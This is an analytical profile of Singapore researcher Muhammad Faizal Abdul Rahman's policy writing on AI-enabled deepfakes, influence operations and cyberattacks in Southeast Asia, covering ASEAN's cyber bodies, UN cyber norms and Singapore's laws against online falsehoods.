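# Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman on AI-enabled cyber threats, deepfakes and disinformation in Southeast Asia

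## Who is Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman, and which institutions does he write about?

Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank in Singapore. He writes short policy papers on cyberattacks, disinformation and other digital threats to Southeast Asia, aimed mostly at officials of Singapore and of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental grouping. He signs some pieces as Muhammad Faizal and others as Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, so citations list him under either name. He holds that AI makes existing threats faster and cheaper to carry out, and that small states can counter them only by joining up their defences.

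Both halves of that position appear in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (Ang and Faizal, 2024), a commentary he wrote with Benjamin Ang, who heads RSIS's Centre of Excellence for National Security. It compares generative AI, which produces text, images and video, to the commercial drone. Cheap drones put airpower within reach of minor military actors, and the commentary argues that off-the-shelf generative AI does the same for "information power". It says such threats "can only be fended off through cooperation between states" because they cross borders. Someone in one country can write a persuasive falsehood, or an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and reach victims thousands of kilometres away. That is a good reason to want warnings from neighbouring states, but it does not prove that a well-defended state would fail alone,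 and a fair amount of Faizal's other writing is about what Singapore does for itself.

Two months earlier, Ang and Faizal (2024) had used Ukraine as an example in *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence*. "Small states need help", they wrote, pointing to the support that Ukraine's cyber defenders received from US Cyber Command and from companies such as Microsoft. Those relationships took years to build, so on this argument Southeast Asian states should start building theirs before a crisis.

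### From government analyst to think tank

Faizal spent many years in government before he joined RSIS. His RSIS biography lists the Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for Singapore's police and internal security, and the National Security Coordination Secretariat, which works across the security agencies. He headed teams there in intelligence analysis, international relations and national security analysis, and he graduated from the police force's command and staff course in 2009. He then worked at the Ministry of Communications and Information on issues where digital security and geopolitics overlap. He has a business degree from the National University of Singapore and a master's in strategic studies from RSIS. Neither degree is technical, and this shows in his writing, which covers little about how malware works and a great deal about which agencies should share information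 about it, and with whom.

At RSIS he belongs to the Regional Security Architecture Programme. Diplomats use "architecture" to mean the forums, agreements and habits of consultation through which a region's states handle security together. The term fits his recommendations, which nearly always concern making better use of existing bodies.

Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and defence minister, set up RSIS's predecessor, the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), in 1996 to inform policymakers about an uncertain Asia after the Cold War. Its first head, the future president S. R. Nathan, insisted that all research be policy-relevant, according to RSIS's *Building the Foundations*. The institute grew into RSIS in 2007, and IDSS is now the research centre within the school where Faizal works. RSIS is part of Nanyang Technological University, but the government is still closely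 involved. Tan chairs the governing board, which sets the school's objectives and approves its budgets. RSIS's *Board of Governors* for 2025–2026 also lists the head of the civil service and the top civil servants of the defence, foreign affairs and home affairs ministries. Faizal used to work for the home affairs ministry.

Those responsible for the policies Faizal writes about also help to govern his workplace, which is worth remembering when he judges Singapore's performance. This does not make him a government spokesman. *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Faizal and Chairunnisa, 2026), which he wrote with the RSIS student researcher Audrey Chairunnisa, carries the standard notice that the views are the authors' own and not the school's official position.

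The same notice describes the RSIS Commentary series as a platform for "timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant commentary". A typical piece is a few pages long. It describes some recent events, usually drawn from news reports, company threat reports and ministers' speeches, explains why they matter for the region, and ends with steps governments could take. The IDSS Papers, another series in which he publishes, follow much the same pattern. These pieces are policy arguments. Faizal does not collect data on attacks, interview the people who respond to them or test whether a measure worked, so a reader who wants to know how much a threat has grown has to check the sources he links to.

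His subjects have changed considerably in ten years, though he was interested in technology from the start. In 2016 and 2017 he wrote about policing and terrorism, including drones, driverless vehicles, smart cameras, police robots and foreign fighters. One title from June 2017 was "Artificial Intelligence: Why It Won't Displace Police Analysts". Between 2018 and 2020 he turned to fake news and then to foreign interference, the subjects of four policy reports, and also wrote about Huawei, 5G and surveillance during the pandemic. ASEAN's cyber and digital defence became his main theme in 2023. Since then he has covered deepfakes (video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show what never happened), the public naming of hackers and, in June 2026, a scheme for continuous regional defence. He also writes about armed forces' own use of AI, as in *AI in Defence* (2025).

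### ASEAN and its defence ministers

ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. They range from Singapore to countries with far smaller cyber agencies and budgets. The ASEAN Charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice a proposal advances unless a government objects strongly enough to stop it. ASEAN is not a military alliance, and its members have no duty to defend one another. Ang and Faizal cited this as a reason to doubt that the region could agree on a cyber non-aggression pact. The agreements that members do reach are hard to enforce. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2024), another Singapore institution, noted that many of the region's cybersecurity agreements and initiatives rely on voluntary compliance.

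Much of ASEAN's work happens in meetings of ministers, each with its own officials and projects. Two of these meetings matter for Faizal's argument, and both deal with cyberattacks. The digital ministers meet under ASEAN's economic pillar, and the defence ministers meet under its political-security pillar.

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) is the senior forum for the region's militaries. In GovInsider's *ASEAN moves to strengthen digital defence cooperation* (2023), Faizal cited a statement by ASEAN's foreign ministers recognising the ADMM as the primary platform for defence establishments, including on cybersecurity. The ADMM-Plus adds eight outside partners: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It works through expert groups, including one on cybersecurity. Because its members include rivals, it can hold exercises and keep them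 talking, but it is poorly suited to sharing secrets.

The defence ministers created their own cyber body, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), in June 2021, and it officially opened at Changi Naval Base in Singapore on 18 July 2023. The "information" in its name refers to disinformation and misinformation, so its remit fits Faizal's interest in deepfakes and influence operations (organised and usually deceptive efforts to shape what people believe or do). According to *ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE)* (2023), a fact sheet from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), ACICE has one centre each for cybersecurity, information and research. All member states have representatives on its advisory board, and the country chairing the ADMM that year also chairs the board.

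ACICE has a modest role. It has sent out monthly threat reports since September 2021, and it runs courses and conferences. In February 2023 it launched the Malware Information Sharing Platform (MISP), where one military can post details of malicious software it has found so that the others can look for it in their own networks. It also has a Telegram channel, the ACICE Chat. Faizal explained in *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026) that the platform and the channel carry only unclassified material. The advisory board does not command any military's cyber troops. Each military defends its own systems against attack, perhaps with better warning than it would have had without ACICE.

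RSIS has co-organised ACICE's main conference, the Digital Defence Symposium, since it began in 2023, and MINDEF's 2023 fact sheet on the ACICE Experts Panel lists Benjamin Ang as a founding member. When Ang and Faizal urge ASEAN's militaries to make more use of ACICE, they are recommending an institution that they know well and that their own school supports.

### The civilian side

A computer emergency response team (CERT) is the group that a government or company calls when someone has broken into its systems. It works out what happened, helps contain the damage and warns others. The ASEAN Regional CERT connects the national teams of the member states. It comes under the digital ministers and began operating in October 2024. Faizal's *Advancing Cyber and Information Security Cooperation in ASEAN*, which RSIS published in January 2023, dates its establishment to October 2022, but members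 were only starting to draft its operating framework then.

Singapore is paying US$10.1 million for it over ten years, according to *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity*, a release from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). That is about a million dollars a year for a region of nearly 700 million people, enough for a meeting place and a programme of exercises but not for a standing force of responders. Singapore shares control of it with other countries through a taskforce, whose coordinating country changes every two years, starting with Malaysia, as Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo told ASEAN's cybersecurity ministers in her opening remarks. At a drill in October 2025, for example, 36 incident responders practised dealing with attacks on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers. CSA's *CERTs from ASEAN Member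 States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* (2025) records that this was the twentieth round of the annual drill and the first held in person.

The CERT shares premises with an older body, the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence (ASCCE), which Singapore announced in 2018 with a budget of S$30 million over five years. The ASCCE is mainly a training centre. CSA's *ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence* lists three functions: research and training on law, strategy and norms; technical training for national CERTs, along with the exchange of open-source threat information; and virtual cyber defence exercises. CSA says more than 900 officials have taken part in the centre's programmes.

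The names of the three bodies are easy to confuse, and two are "centres of excellence" in Singapore. The table groups them by the side they belong to.

| Body | Side | Under whom | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACICE | Military | ASEAN's defence ministers | Sharing unclassified threat information, research and training, on disinformation as well as cyberattacks |
| ASEAN Regional CERT | Civilian | ASEAN's digital ministers | Linking national response teams, running exercises |
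| ASCCE | Civilian | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Training officials, housing the Regional CERT |

Faizal's main proposal depends on that second column. In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* he calls the Regional CERT "strictly civilian" and ACICE's sharing channels "strictly military", although the two sides often face the same threats. Hackers inside a telephone company's network threaten its customers and any army that uses its lines. Under the present arrangement, the civilian team could learn of the break-in through one regional channel while the military learned of it through another, or not at all. Faizal proposes continuous cooperation between the two sides, which he calls Advanced Persistent Defence. The January 2023 paper already contained a call for the digital and defence ministers' tracks to coordinate.

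The same split affects work with technology companies. In July 2024, Ang and Faizal called private-sector help crucial because private owners hold most essential computer systems. They observed that the region worked with the tech industry through civilian centres, and they wanted the defence sector to collaborate with it more.

### The UN cyber norms

Civilian and military defenders do share one text, the eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace that a United Nations group of government experts agreed on in 2015. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on states to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The norms are voluntary and non-binding, though some overlap with states' existing duties under international law.

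Faizal returns to three of the norms. Under the first, states should cooperate on measures that make the use of information technology more stable and secure, and should help to prevent practices that threaten international peace. He counts Singapore's support for the regional centres as this kind of cooperation. Under the third, as worded in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C*, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". Under the seventh, each state should protect its own critical infrastructure, meaning the systems behind essential services such as power, hospitals and telecommunications. Damage to other states' critical infrastructure is covered by a separate norm, the sixth, which asks states not to cause it.

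The third norm is the most ambiguous. The word "knowingly" could excuse a government that cannot see what is happening on its networks or prefers not to look. In law, only states commit internationally wrongful acts, but Faizal also applies the norm to Singapore's arrests of criminal hackers. The fourth norm, on cooperation against crime and terrorism, seems to fit some of those cases better.

ASEAN's ministers in charge of cybersecurity subscribed to all eleven norms in principle at a 2018 meeting in Singapore, according to CSA's *Singapore International Cyber Week 2018*. ASEAN (2025) has since published a checklist for implementing each norm. The militaries are further behind. According to MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026), Joseph Leong, the top civil servant in Singapore's defence ministry and a member of the RSIS board,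 said in July 2026 that Singapore would work towards "a consensus to collectively implement" the norms among ASEAN's defence establishments when it chairs the ADMM in 2027, nine years after the civilian ministers' meeting.

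## What does he say AI changes in cyberattacks, scams and influence operations?

Faizal wants ASEAN's centres and the UN norms to counter a threat that he was already linking to AI in 2017. That October, five years before ChatGPT, he and V S Suguna described in *Chatbots* (2017) how the internet helped criminals and terrorists find victims, communicate and radicalise people. They wrote that as chatbots became common, it "may be a matter of time" before such groups used them to stay ahead of the police.

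By 2024 he had real cases to draw on, and he made his argument in most detail in two commentaries he wrote that year with Benjamin Ang. Most of the tactics they describe are old: forgery, fraud, propaganda and phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords). They say AI lets more people use these tactics and makes the results more convincing.

### From selling cryptocurrency to faking foreign policy

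The July 2024 commentary on deepfakes begins with fraud. In 2023 someone doctored video and audio of Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, so that he seemed to promote a cryptocurrency scheme in a television interview. Similar videos impersonated Lawrence Wong, then his deputy and now prime minister. In March 2025 Wong warned of more deepfakes that used his face to sell cryptocurrency, money-making schemes and help with permanent residency applications, according to The Star's *Deepfakes of Singapore PM used to sell crypto and permanent residency programme* (2025).

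In two deepfake videos that surfaced in June 2024, Lee appeared to comment on relations between the United States and China and on the South China Sea. The videos drew more than 190,000 views on TikTok before their removal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 988*. Lee said that the motive "may not be commercial, but their malicious intent is clear", as quoted in The Star's *S'pore's SM Lee warns public against deepfake videos of him* (2024).

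Ang and Faizal argue that these videos turned deepfakes from a police matter into a defence matter. Foreigners who do not know Lee well could mistake the invented opinions for his own and trust Singapore less. They add that hostile information campaigns have been used to weaken societies before fighting, and that it is "not difficult to imagine" fakes of Singapore's ministers being used the same way in a crisis. This is a concern about the future, and they name no foreign official or public that believed the Lee videos.

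A scammer can also make money by fooling only a handful of the many thousands of people who see the scam. But someone who fakes a statement on foreign policy has to convince people who matter to that policy, and many of them can phone the foreign ministry to check.

### How a fake and a hack could work together

The commentary's main wartime example is a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, which hackers posted on a Ukrainian news website early in the Russian invasion. They also spread it on social media. The video was then exposed and removed, and Ukraine's soldiers kept fighting.

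Ang and Faizal do not set out the danger stage by stage, but their examples suggest how a crisis could unfold:

1. Hackers place a fake on a channel that people trust. A reader who would ignore an anonymous account may believe the same video on a familiar news site.
2. Another cyberattack slows the correction. Ang and Faizal cite accusations that Russia disrupted Ukraine's telephone and electricity networks, along with its air raid alerts and payment terminals. A government in that position would struggle to tell its own people that a video was false.
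3. A foreign government sees what looks like an order to attack and has little time to check it. If it puts its forces on alert as a precaution, the country whose leader was impersonated sees real military movements and responds to those.
4. Investigators cannot quickly say who made the fake or carried out the hack, so each government may blame the other for the work of a third party.

The fourth step is Ang and Faizal's own warning. They describe the third only by its result, a fake that "heightened tensions to the point of unintentional conflict", and they give no case in which all four steps happened. The third step looks the least certain, since governments rarely move forces because of an online clip when they can check it through diplomats, satellites and military hotlines. It becomes more plausible if the two sides already expect a clash.

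That was roughly the situation in the commentary's Southeast Asian example, a fake recording of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, ordering his armed forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. Maitem reports in *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China* that a voice like his said he could no longer let China's actions hurt Filipinos. His office replied that "no such directive exists", and officials worried about the effect on foreign policy.

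Ang and Faizal date the recording to May 2024, but Rappler, a Philippine news site, carried the presidential office's warning about it on 23 April. The error may come from a later video that combined the false order with false remarks about Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024) debunked that video on 10 May.

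The recording spread through YouTube and Facebook, apparently without any help from a hack, and Ang and Faizal report no Chinese reaction to it. It is therefore a weak example of near-war, but a better one of uncertain blame. Within days, a presidential spokeswoman said the country's technology department suspected a "foreign actor", but she did not elaborate (Flores, 2024, *'Foreign actor' seen behind BBM audio deepfake*). Less than two weeks later, The Atlas News, a small outlet, pointed to a domestic culprit in its headline, *Pro Duterte group or individual likely behind deepfake audio of Philippine president* (2024).

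If the domestic explanation is right, a quarrel between Filipino politicians led officials to suspect foreign involvement. Manila did not publicly name a country, which limited the damage. The content of a fake may not show who made it either, because a foreign operator and a local partisan could easily post the same thing. Fulcrum's *Artificial intelligence is intensifying South China Sea disputes in the Philippines* describes a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile pictures, that promoted both pro-China messages and flattering stories about Duterte.

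The commentary gives too little attention to some of its other cases. Someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv held video calls with the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna. Another caller posed as a former Ukrainian president to reach David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary. These impostors didn't need a mass audience because they were speaking directly to people in office.

### Cheap content and small audiences

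In their September 2024 commentary for RSIS, Ang and Faizal discussed influence operations that use AI to produce text in bulk. Their main example was a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had linked to Iran and banned the month before. The operators used the accounts to write long articles for five websites posing as progressive or conservative news outlets, and short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Their subjects included the US presidential election, Gaza and Scottish independence. They mixed in posts about beauty and fashion, possibly to seem more authentic.

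Ang and Faizal cite the case as evidence of "evolving and disruptive risks" to national and regional security, but they leave out OpenAI's finding that the operation had almost no audience. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of the second category on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of impact published by the Brookings Institution, where one is the lowest. The second category covers operations that are active on several platforms but that real people have not visibly picked up.

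OpenAI has a commercial interest in playing down the harm done with its product, though outsiders can check likes and shares fairly easily. It said much the same about the covert operations it had reported in May 2024. Its findings cover only the operations it caught, so they cannot show that AI had no effect on the 2024 elections. They do mean that the commentary's leading example is weak evidence that AI affected them.

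The same findings make the comparison between generative AI and cheap drones less persuasive. A drone does damage once it reaches its target, but an article has no effect until people read and believe it, and AI has done much more to make articles easier to write than to help them find readers. The comparison works better for persistence, because banned accounts, like cheap drones, are easy to replace. By June 2025 the Iranian operators had come back, prompting ChatGPT in Persian for comments on American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) records a second round of bans.

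The September commentary gives a strategic reason and an operational one for ASEAN to worry about an Iranian campaign aimed at American voters. The strategic reason is that such an operation could deepen divisions in American society and affect US foreign and defence policy. Other major powers would then adjust their own military postures, with consequences for Southeast Asia. Each step depends on the one before it, and the Iranian campaign failed at the first because hardly anyone saw the material.

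The operational reason, that such material easily crosses borders, is stronger, especially for phishing. A phishing email does not need a large audience, since one careless employee can let an intruder in. Ang and Faizal note that Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier disrupted groups with apparent links to Russia, Iran, China and North Korea that used AI for phishing and malware research. One of them, the North Korea-linked Emerald Sleet, had used AI tools to identify experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific. Ang and Faizal, who are such experts themselves, call this ominous.

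### Detecting fakes and doubting real footage

Ang and Faizal briefly say that the detection tools available in 2024 were still not good enough to catch AI-generated deepfakes, and that as fakes spread, people with little digital literacy might start to mistake genuine material for fake. The second problem matters in their crisis scenario because a leader would naturally respond to a fake video with a real one, which some people might not believe.

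Only about a quarter of Singaporeans could tell deepfakes from real videos unaided in a survey by CSA, the country's cyber agency, according to Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent*. Software can also mistake real recordings for fakes. *China's AI voice clone debate* (Metteo, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Shen Anyu, a well-known Chinese voice actor, had complained that copies of his voice were so common that some platforms took the original for AI. This software error is little evidence of what the public believes, but the same error could affect a government's genuine broadcast.

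Better detection might also achieve less than the commentary implies. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, was asked about hundreds of videos that used the likeness of the Chinese businessman Jack Ma to spread falsehoods about Singapore. He said that viewers keep watching material they half suspect is synthetic, so "detection does not equal rejection", as quoted in NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*. Similarly, Lingua Sinica reports that AI videos of invented protests in China drew hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok although they carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some of those viewers may have known the videos were fake, which is one reason to be careful with view counts.

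### Fakes aimed at Singapore since 2025

Singapore's general election of May 2025 was an early test of the fears in the July commentary. Parliament had by then outlawed deepfakes of candidates during campaigns. AI-generated political videos did appear. OECD's *Surge in AI-generated Political Videos Ahead of Singapore Elections* (2025) classes them as a harm that had already happened, on the grounds that manipulated videos were circulating and might have broken the law. Neither is evidence that the videos changed any voter's mind.

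Much larger campaigns followed. In February 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA analysed nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos in Chinese, from more than 30 channels. Seven in ten attacked Wong, mostly with invented stories of political infighting and threats to his leadership. The videos had millions of views, but experts suggested that bots might be responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. YouTube closed the channels that CNA had flagged, Malay Mail (2026) reported, but new videos soon replaced some of those removed. The government decided against ordering corrections, pointing out that YouTube had removed most of the accounts itself, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026).

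The next wave, like the fake Lee videos, was about foreign policy. On 12 May 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that at least 40 Chinese-language videos had spread on platforms such as Douyin and WeChat since April. The speakers called Singapore ungrateful to China and too close to the United States. They used almost the same words, which is one reason to think the videos were deepfakes, according to the summary in Ground News' *Deepfake videos accusing Singapore of favouring the US over China spread online* (2026).

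In July CNA found about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had more than three million views in total (CNA, *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, 2026). The network had at least 30 accounts and reused voices and scripts to make it look as though many people held the same opinion, according to Thairath's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026).

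These investigations support what Ang and Faizal say about supply. Fakes of and about Singapore's leaders have become plentiful, and they keep coming back after platforms remove them. The published findings count videos, accounts and views, which provide much less evidence about persuasion. A view may come from a bot, from someone who scrolled on after two seconds or from someone who didn't take the video seriously. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the videos with those of similar people who did not, or survey the same people before and after.

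The motive is often unclear as well, which complicates the commentary's division between commercial scams and political threats. Kok and Yew (2026) write in *Inside China’s traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* that Chinese commentators who run their own channels are mostly motivated by money and see sensational stories about foreign countries as low risk and high reward. Shared scripts could therefore come from a state campaign or from many people copying whatever earns clicks. An RSIS commentary on the Chinese-language videos, *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026), likewise allows for either political or commercial motives.

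Singapore's government faced the same question over 14 posts it blocked, mostly in Chinese, which suggested that Indians were overrunning the country. Edwin Tong, the law minister, said in June 2026 that the posts probably came from foreign internet users acting on their own and that there was no evidence of a government campaign, according to The Star's *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore* (2026). The following month, *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026) reported that the authorities were seeing more fake and AI-generated material arrive. Material posted for profit can still turn Singaporeans against one another, but a government that treated it as a hostile state's work would be making the mistake that Ang and Faizal warned about in 2024.

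### Frontier models and faster attacks

By June 2026 Faizal's emphasis had moved from fake content to hacking. In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* he wrote of "the growing risk that frontier AI models could create malware and accelerate cyberattacks today". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. He does not develop the point, but he links to a CNA explainer on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Elsewhere in the paper he says briefly that cyber threats have grown more sophisticated, particularly because of advances in AI.

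Faizal says nothing more in the paper about what AI does for attackers. His two main cases are a hacking group's intrusion into Singapore's telecommunications sector and a cybercrime syndicate's use of PlugX, malware more than a decade old. He attributes neither to AI. His proposal for continuous regional defence would make about as much sense without frontier models, although they make it more urgent.

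The official warning behind that urgency came on 15 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic unveiled a preview of Mythos. In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), CSA said frontier AI models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a software flaw and build a way to exploit it from months to hours. It judged that their ability to analyse software and find weaknesses was close to that of human practitioners, or complemented it.

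Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of critical flaws during its development, some in major operating systems and web browsers, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore warns of cyber risks from Frontier AI models* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos could assist more sophisticated attacks than widely used AI tools could. Within three weeks of the advisory, Singaporean MPs were asking whether AI-enabled attacks could become a new kind of systemic financial risk, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

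Speed matters because defenders need time to fix flaws. When a flaw becomes public, the software's maker has to write a fix, and each organisation that uses the software has to test and install it. Attackers can use the flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. An organisation that installs fixes every few weeks is fairly safe if attackers need months to work out how to use the flaw, but exposed for most of those weeks if they need only hours. A monthly threat report, like those ASEAN's military cyber centre sends out, would then arrive far too late to help.

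The same models can help defenders, and CSA recommended using AI to look for weaknesses before attackers do. Much of its other advice was ordinary good practice, such as fixing flaws promptly, strengthening log-ins and reducing access rights. It also said there were "no indications" at that point that anyone was misusing the new capabilities, meaning the much stronger abilities of the newest models in April 2026. Hackers had already used earlier AI models, and Microsoft and OpenAI had disrupted some of these groups two years before. Anthropic has released newer versions of Mythos since CSA's statement.

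Faizal's later claim, about frontier models, therefore rests on different evidence from his earlier one, about influence operations. Investigators have found plenty of AI use in influence operations but little proof of effect. Tests and the developer's own results show that frontier models have a powerful capability, though CSA had yet to see attackers exploit it. That capability is still the better reason for alarm, because an intruder inside a telephone network can do damage without persuading anyone.

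## How does he think Singapore should defend itself?

In *Strategizing Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference in Singapore*, a 2019 article, Faizal favored deterring foreign interference by denying whoever is responsible any gain from it, rather than by punishing them. He reasoned that a small state can't hurt a large one much, and may suffer more than its target because their economies depend on each other. His example was Huang Jing, a professor whom Singapore expelled in 2017 and whom Faizal describes as an agent of influence for a foreign state, which he does not name. The expulsion disrupted an effort in which that state had invested time and resources, and Singapore did not have to retaliate.

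Most of his later recommendations are forms of denial, though he doesn't always use the word. In *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (2019), he listed four things to protect: infrastructure, information, ideas and individuals. He recommended cyber defences and a wider choice of suppliers to protect the first two. He recommended education to protect ideas and individuals, along with better intelligence on foreign states that court politicians and policymakers.

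### Teaching people to resist falsehoods

Faizal had already worked on the education part in 2018, when he co-wrote *Fake News* with five others (Vasu, Ang and colleagues, 2018). They sorted falsehoods into five kinds: campaigns to undermine national security, domestic political misinformation, rumours that go viral, satire, and stories invented for money. They warned that lumping all falsehoods together could lead to ineffective policies. But to use their scheme, officials need to know why someone spread a story, and often nobody does, as with the Chinese-language videos about Singapore in 2026.

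The six authors thought laws were useful but not enough. Companies based abroad may try to evade them, the term "fake news" is vague enough to invite political abuse, and people who spread harmful material can move to closed platforms such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The report also recommends teaching people to check what they read, answering falsehoods quickly and using speakers the audience trusts. It warns against bland official rebuttals, because contradicting people may strengthen their belief. The footnote for that claim cites a Forbes article, which is weak support for advice on how a government should respond in a crisis.

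*Countering Fake News*, a survey of other countries' measures that Faizal co-wrote in March 2018, arranges similar tools by when governments should use them. It recommends that they prepare before an obvious target such as an election, keep fact-checkers and a crisis communications plan ready, and build media literacy over the long term. According to the survey, it was too early to judge what the new laws had achieved.

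Faizal himself emphasised the long term. In *Critical Thinking*, which he wrote for Channel NewsAsia days after a parliamentary committee reported on online falsehoods in September 2018, he called critical thinking "perhaps the most important countermeasure". He argued that laws and cyber tools might deter or disrupt those who spread falsehoods, but do little to make the audience more resilient.

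He borrowed two ideas from research on extremism. In moral disengagement, people stop seeing members of another group as human, which makes it easier to accept and pass on harmful stories about them. In advantageous comparison, people excuse a bad act on the grounds that the other side has done worse. A respectable party supporter might use this excuse to justify spreading a rumour about opponents who have also lied.

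Both ideas are still useful because neither requires people to spot a fake. Most Singaporeans struggle to identify deepfakes unaided, but anyone can notice that a video invites contempt for Indians, for example, and decide not to share it. The approach would do less against a fake of a senior politician discussing China, because that exploits trust in the speaker. Faizal cites no evidence that such teaching works, and he asks whether Singapore already expects too much of its people.

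Two reports he co-wrote in 2020 dealt with interference by foreign governments. *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* asked states to define the red lines that foreigners must not cross in another country's politics. *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference* defined interference as deliberate, covert and deceptive action, taken with hostile intent, to disrupt a country's politics and policies. It cautioned governments not to mistake legitimate foreign activity for interference. It recommended that they first understand the adversary's objectives, then assess their own weaknesses, set goals, form a task force, and finally counter specific tactics where necessary. This sequence suits a slow campaign, such as the cultivation of a professor over several years. A deepfake in the last week of an election would leave no time for it unless the government had already completed the early steps.

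### What the deepfake laws cover

Singapore has since relied heavily on law. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets the government block or take down false statements that undermine the public interest. It covers deepfakes that make false factual claims, but not those that cause harm without making such claims, according to a summary of a student case study by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026).

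On 15 October 2024, Parliament added a ban on publishing online content during the election period that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not (Chin, 2024, *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*). The ban does not cover private messages or small closed groups, and people who unknowingly reshare a fake have a defence (Chin, 2024, *Bill passed to ban digitally manipulated content of candidates during elections*). Those exceptions protect ordinary conversation, but people also tend to believe what they receive in a family chat group. The ban would not have covered the fake videos of Lee Hsien Loong on foreign policy, since they appeared outside an election.

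A newer law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, is meant to help victims. Parliament adopted it on 5 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act including content moderation regulation* (2026). It took effect on 29 June 2026, along with a commission where victims can seek "timely redress", according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). The law also gives victims new grounds to sue.

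The commission began by handling five harms, which the law firm Rajah & Tann listed in *Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026): harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. Eight more categories will follow. A sexual deepfake of a private person seems to fit under intimate image abuse, but a deepfake of a minister talking about the South China Sea hardly fits any of the five.

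The Lee Kuan Yew School summary criticises Singapore's measures as reactive and ineffective against deepfakes made abroad. It describes a case at the Singapore Sports School in which AI-generated intimate images of students kept resurfacing after law enforcement stepped in. Critical thinking would not have helped those students much, because such images humiliate their victims even when everyone knows they are fake.

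### Naming a group but no country

On 18 July 2025 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. UNC3886 is an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and well-resourced group that stays hidden in a network for a long time. Mandiant, a Google-owned cybersecurity company, gave the group its name and links it to China. When reporters asked Shanmugam about that link the next day, he called it "speculative" and declined to discuss it, but the Chinese embassy still objected.

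Faizal explained and largely defended this restraint a week later in a commentary that RSIS republished as *As Cyber Threats Grow, Singapore Walks a Careful Line* (2025). He says technical attribution rests on forensic evidence of tactics, while political attribution rests on intelligence. He argues that Singapore prefers technical attribution because it exposes a group without shaming the country the group may operate from.

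Specialists usually distinguish technical from political attribution. Technical attribution identifies the machines, malware and hackers behind an intrusion, and analysts may use secret intelligence as well as forensics to do this. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a state responsible. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, comes close to this usage in *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*. She lists technical attribution among the things a government may do before it says anything in public, and she uses "full" public attribution to mean naming the state.

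Faizal's definition could suggest that Singapore had only forensic evidence, but Shanmugam's refusal to discuss China does not show what Singapore's intelligence agencies know.

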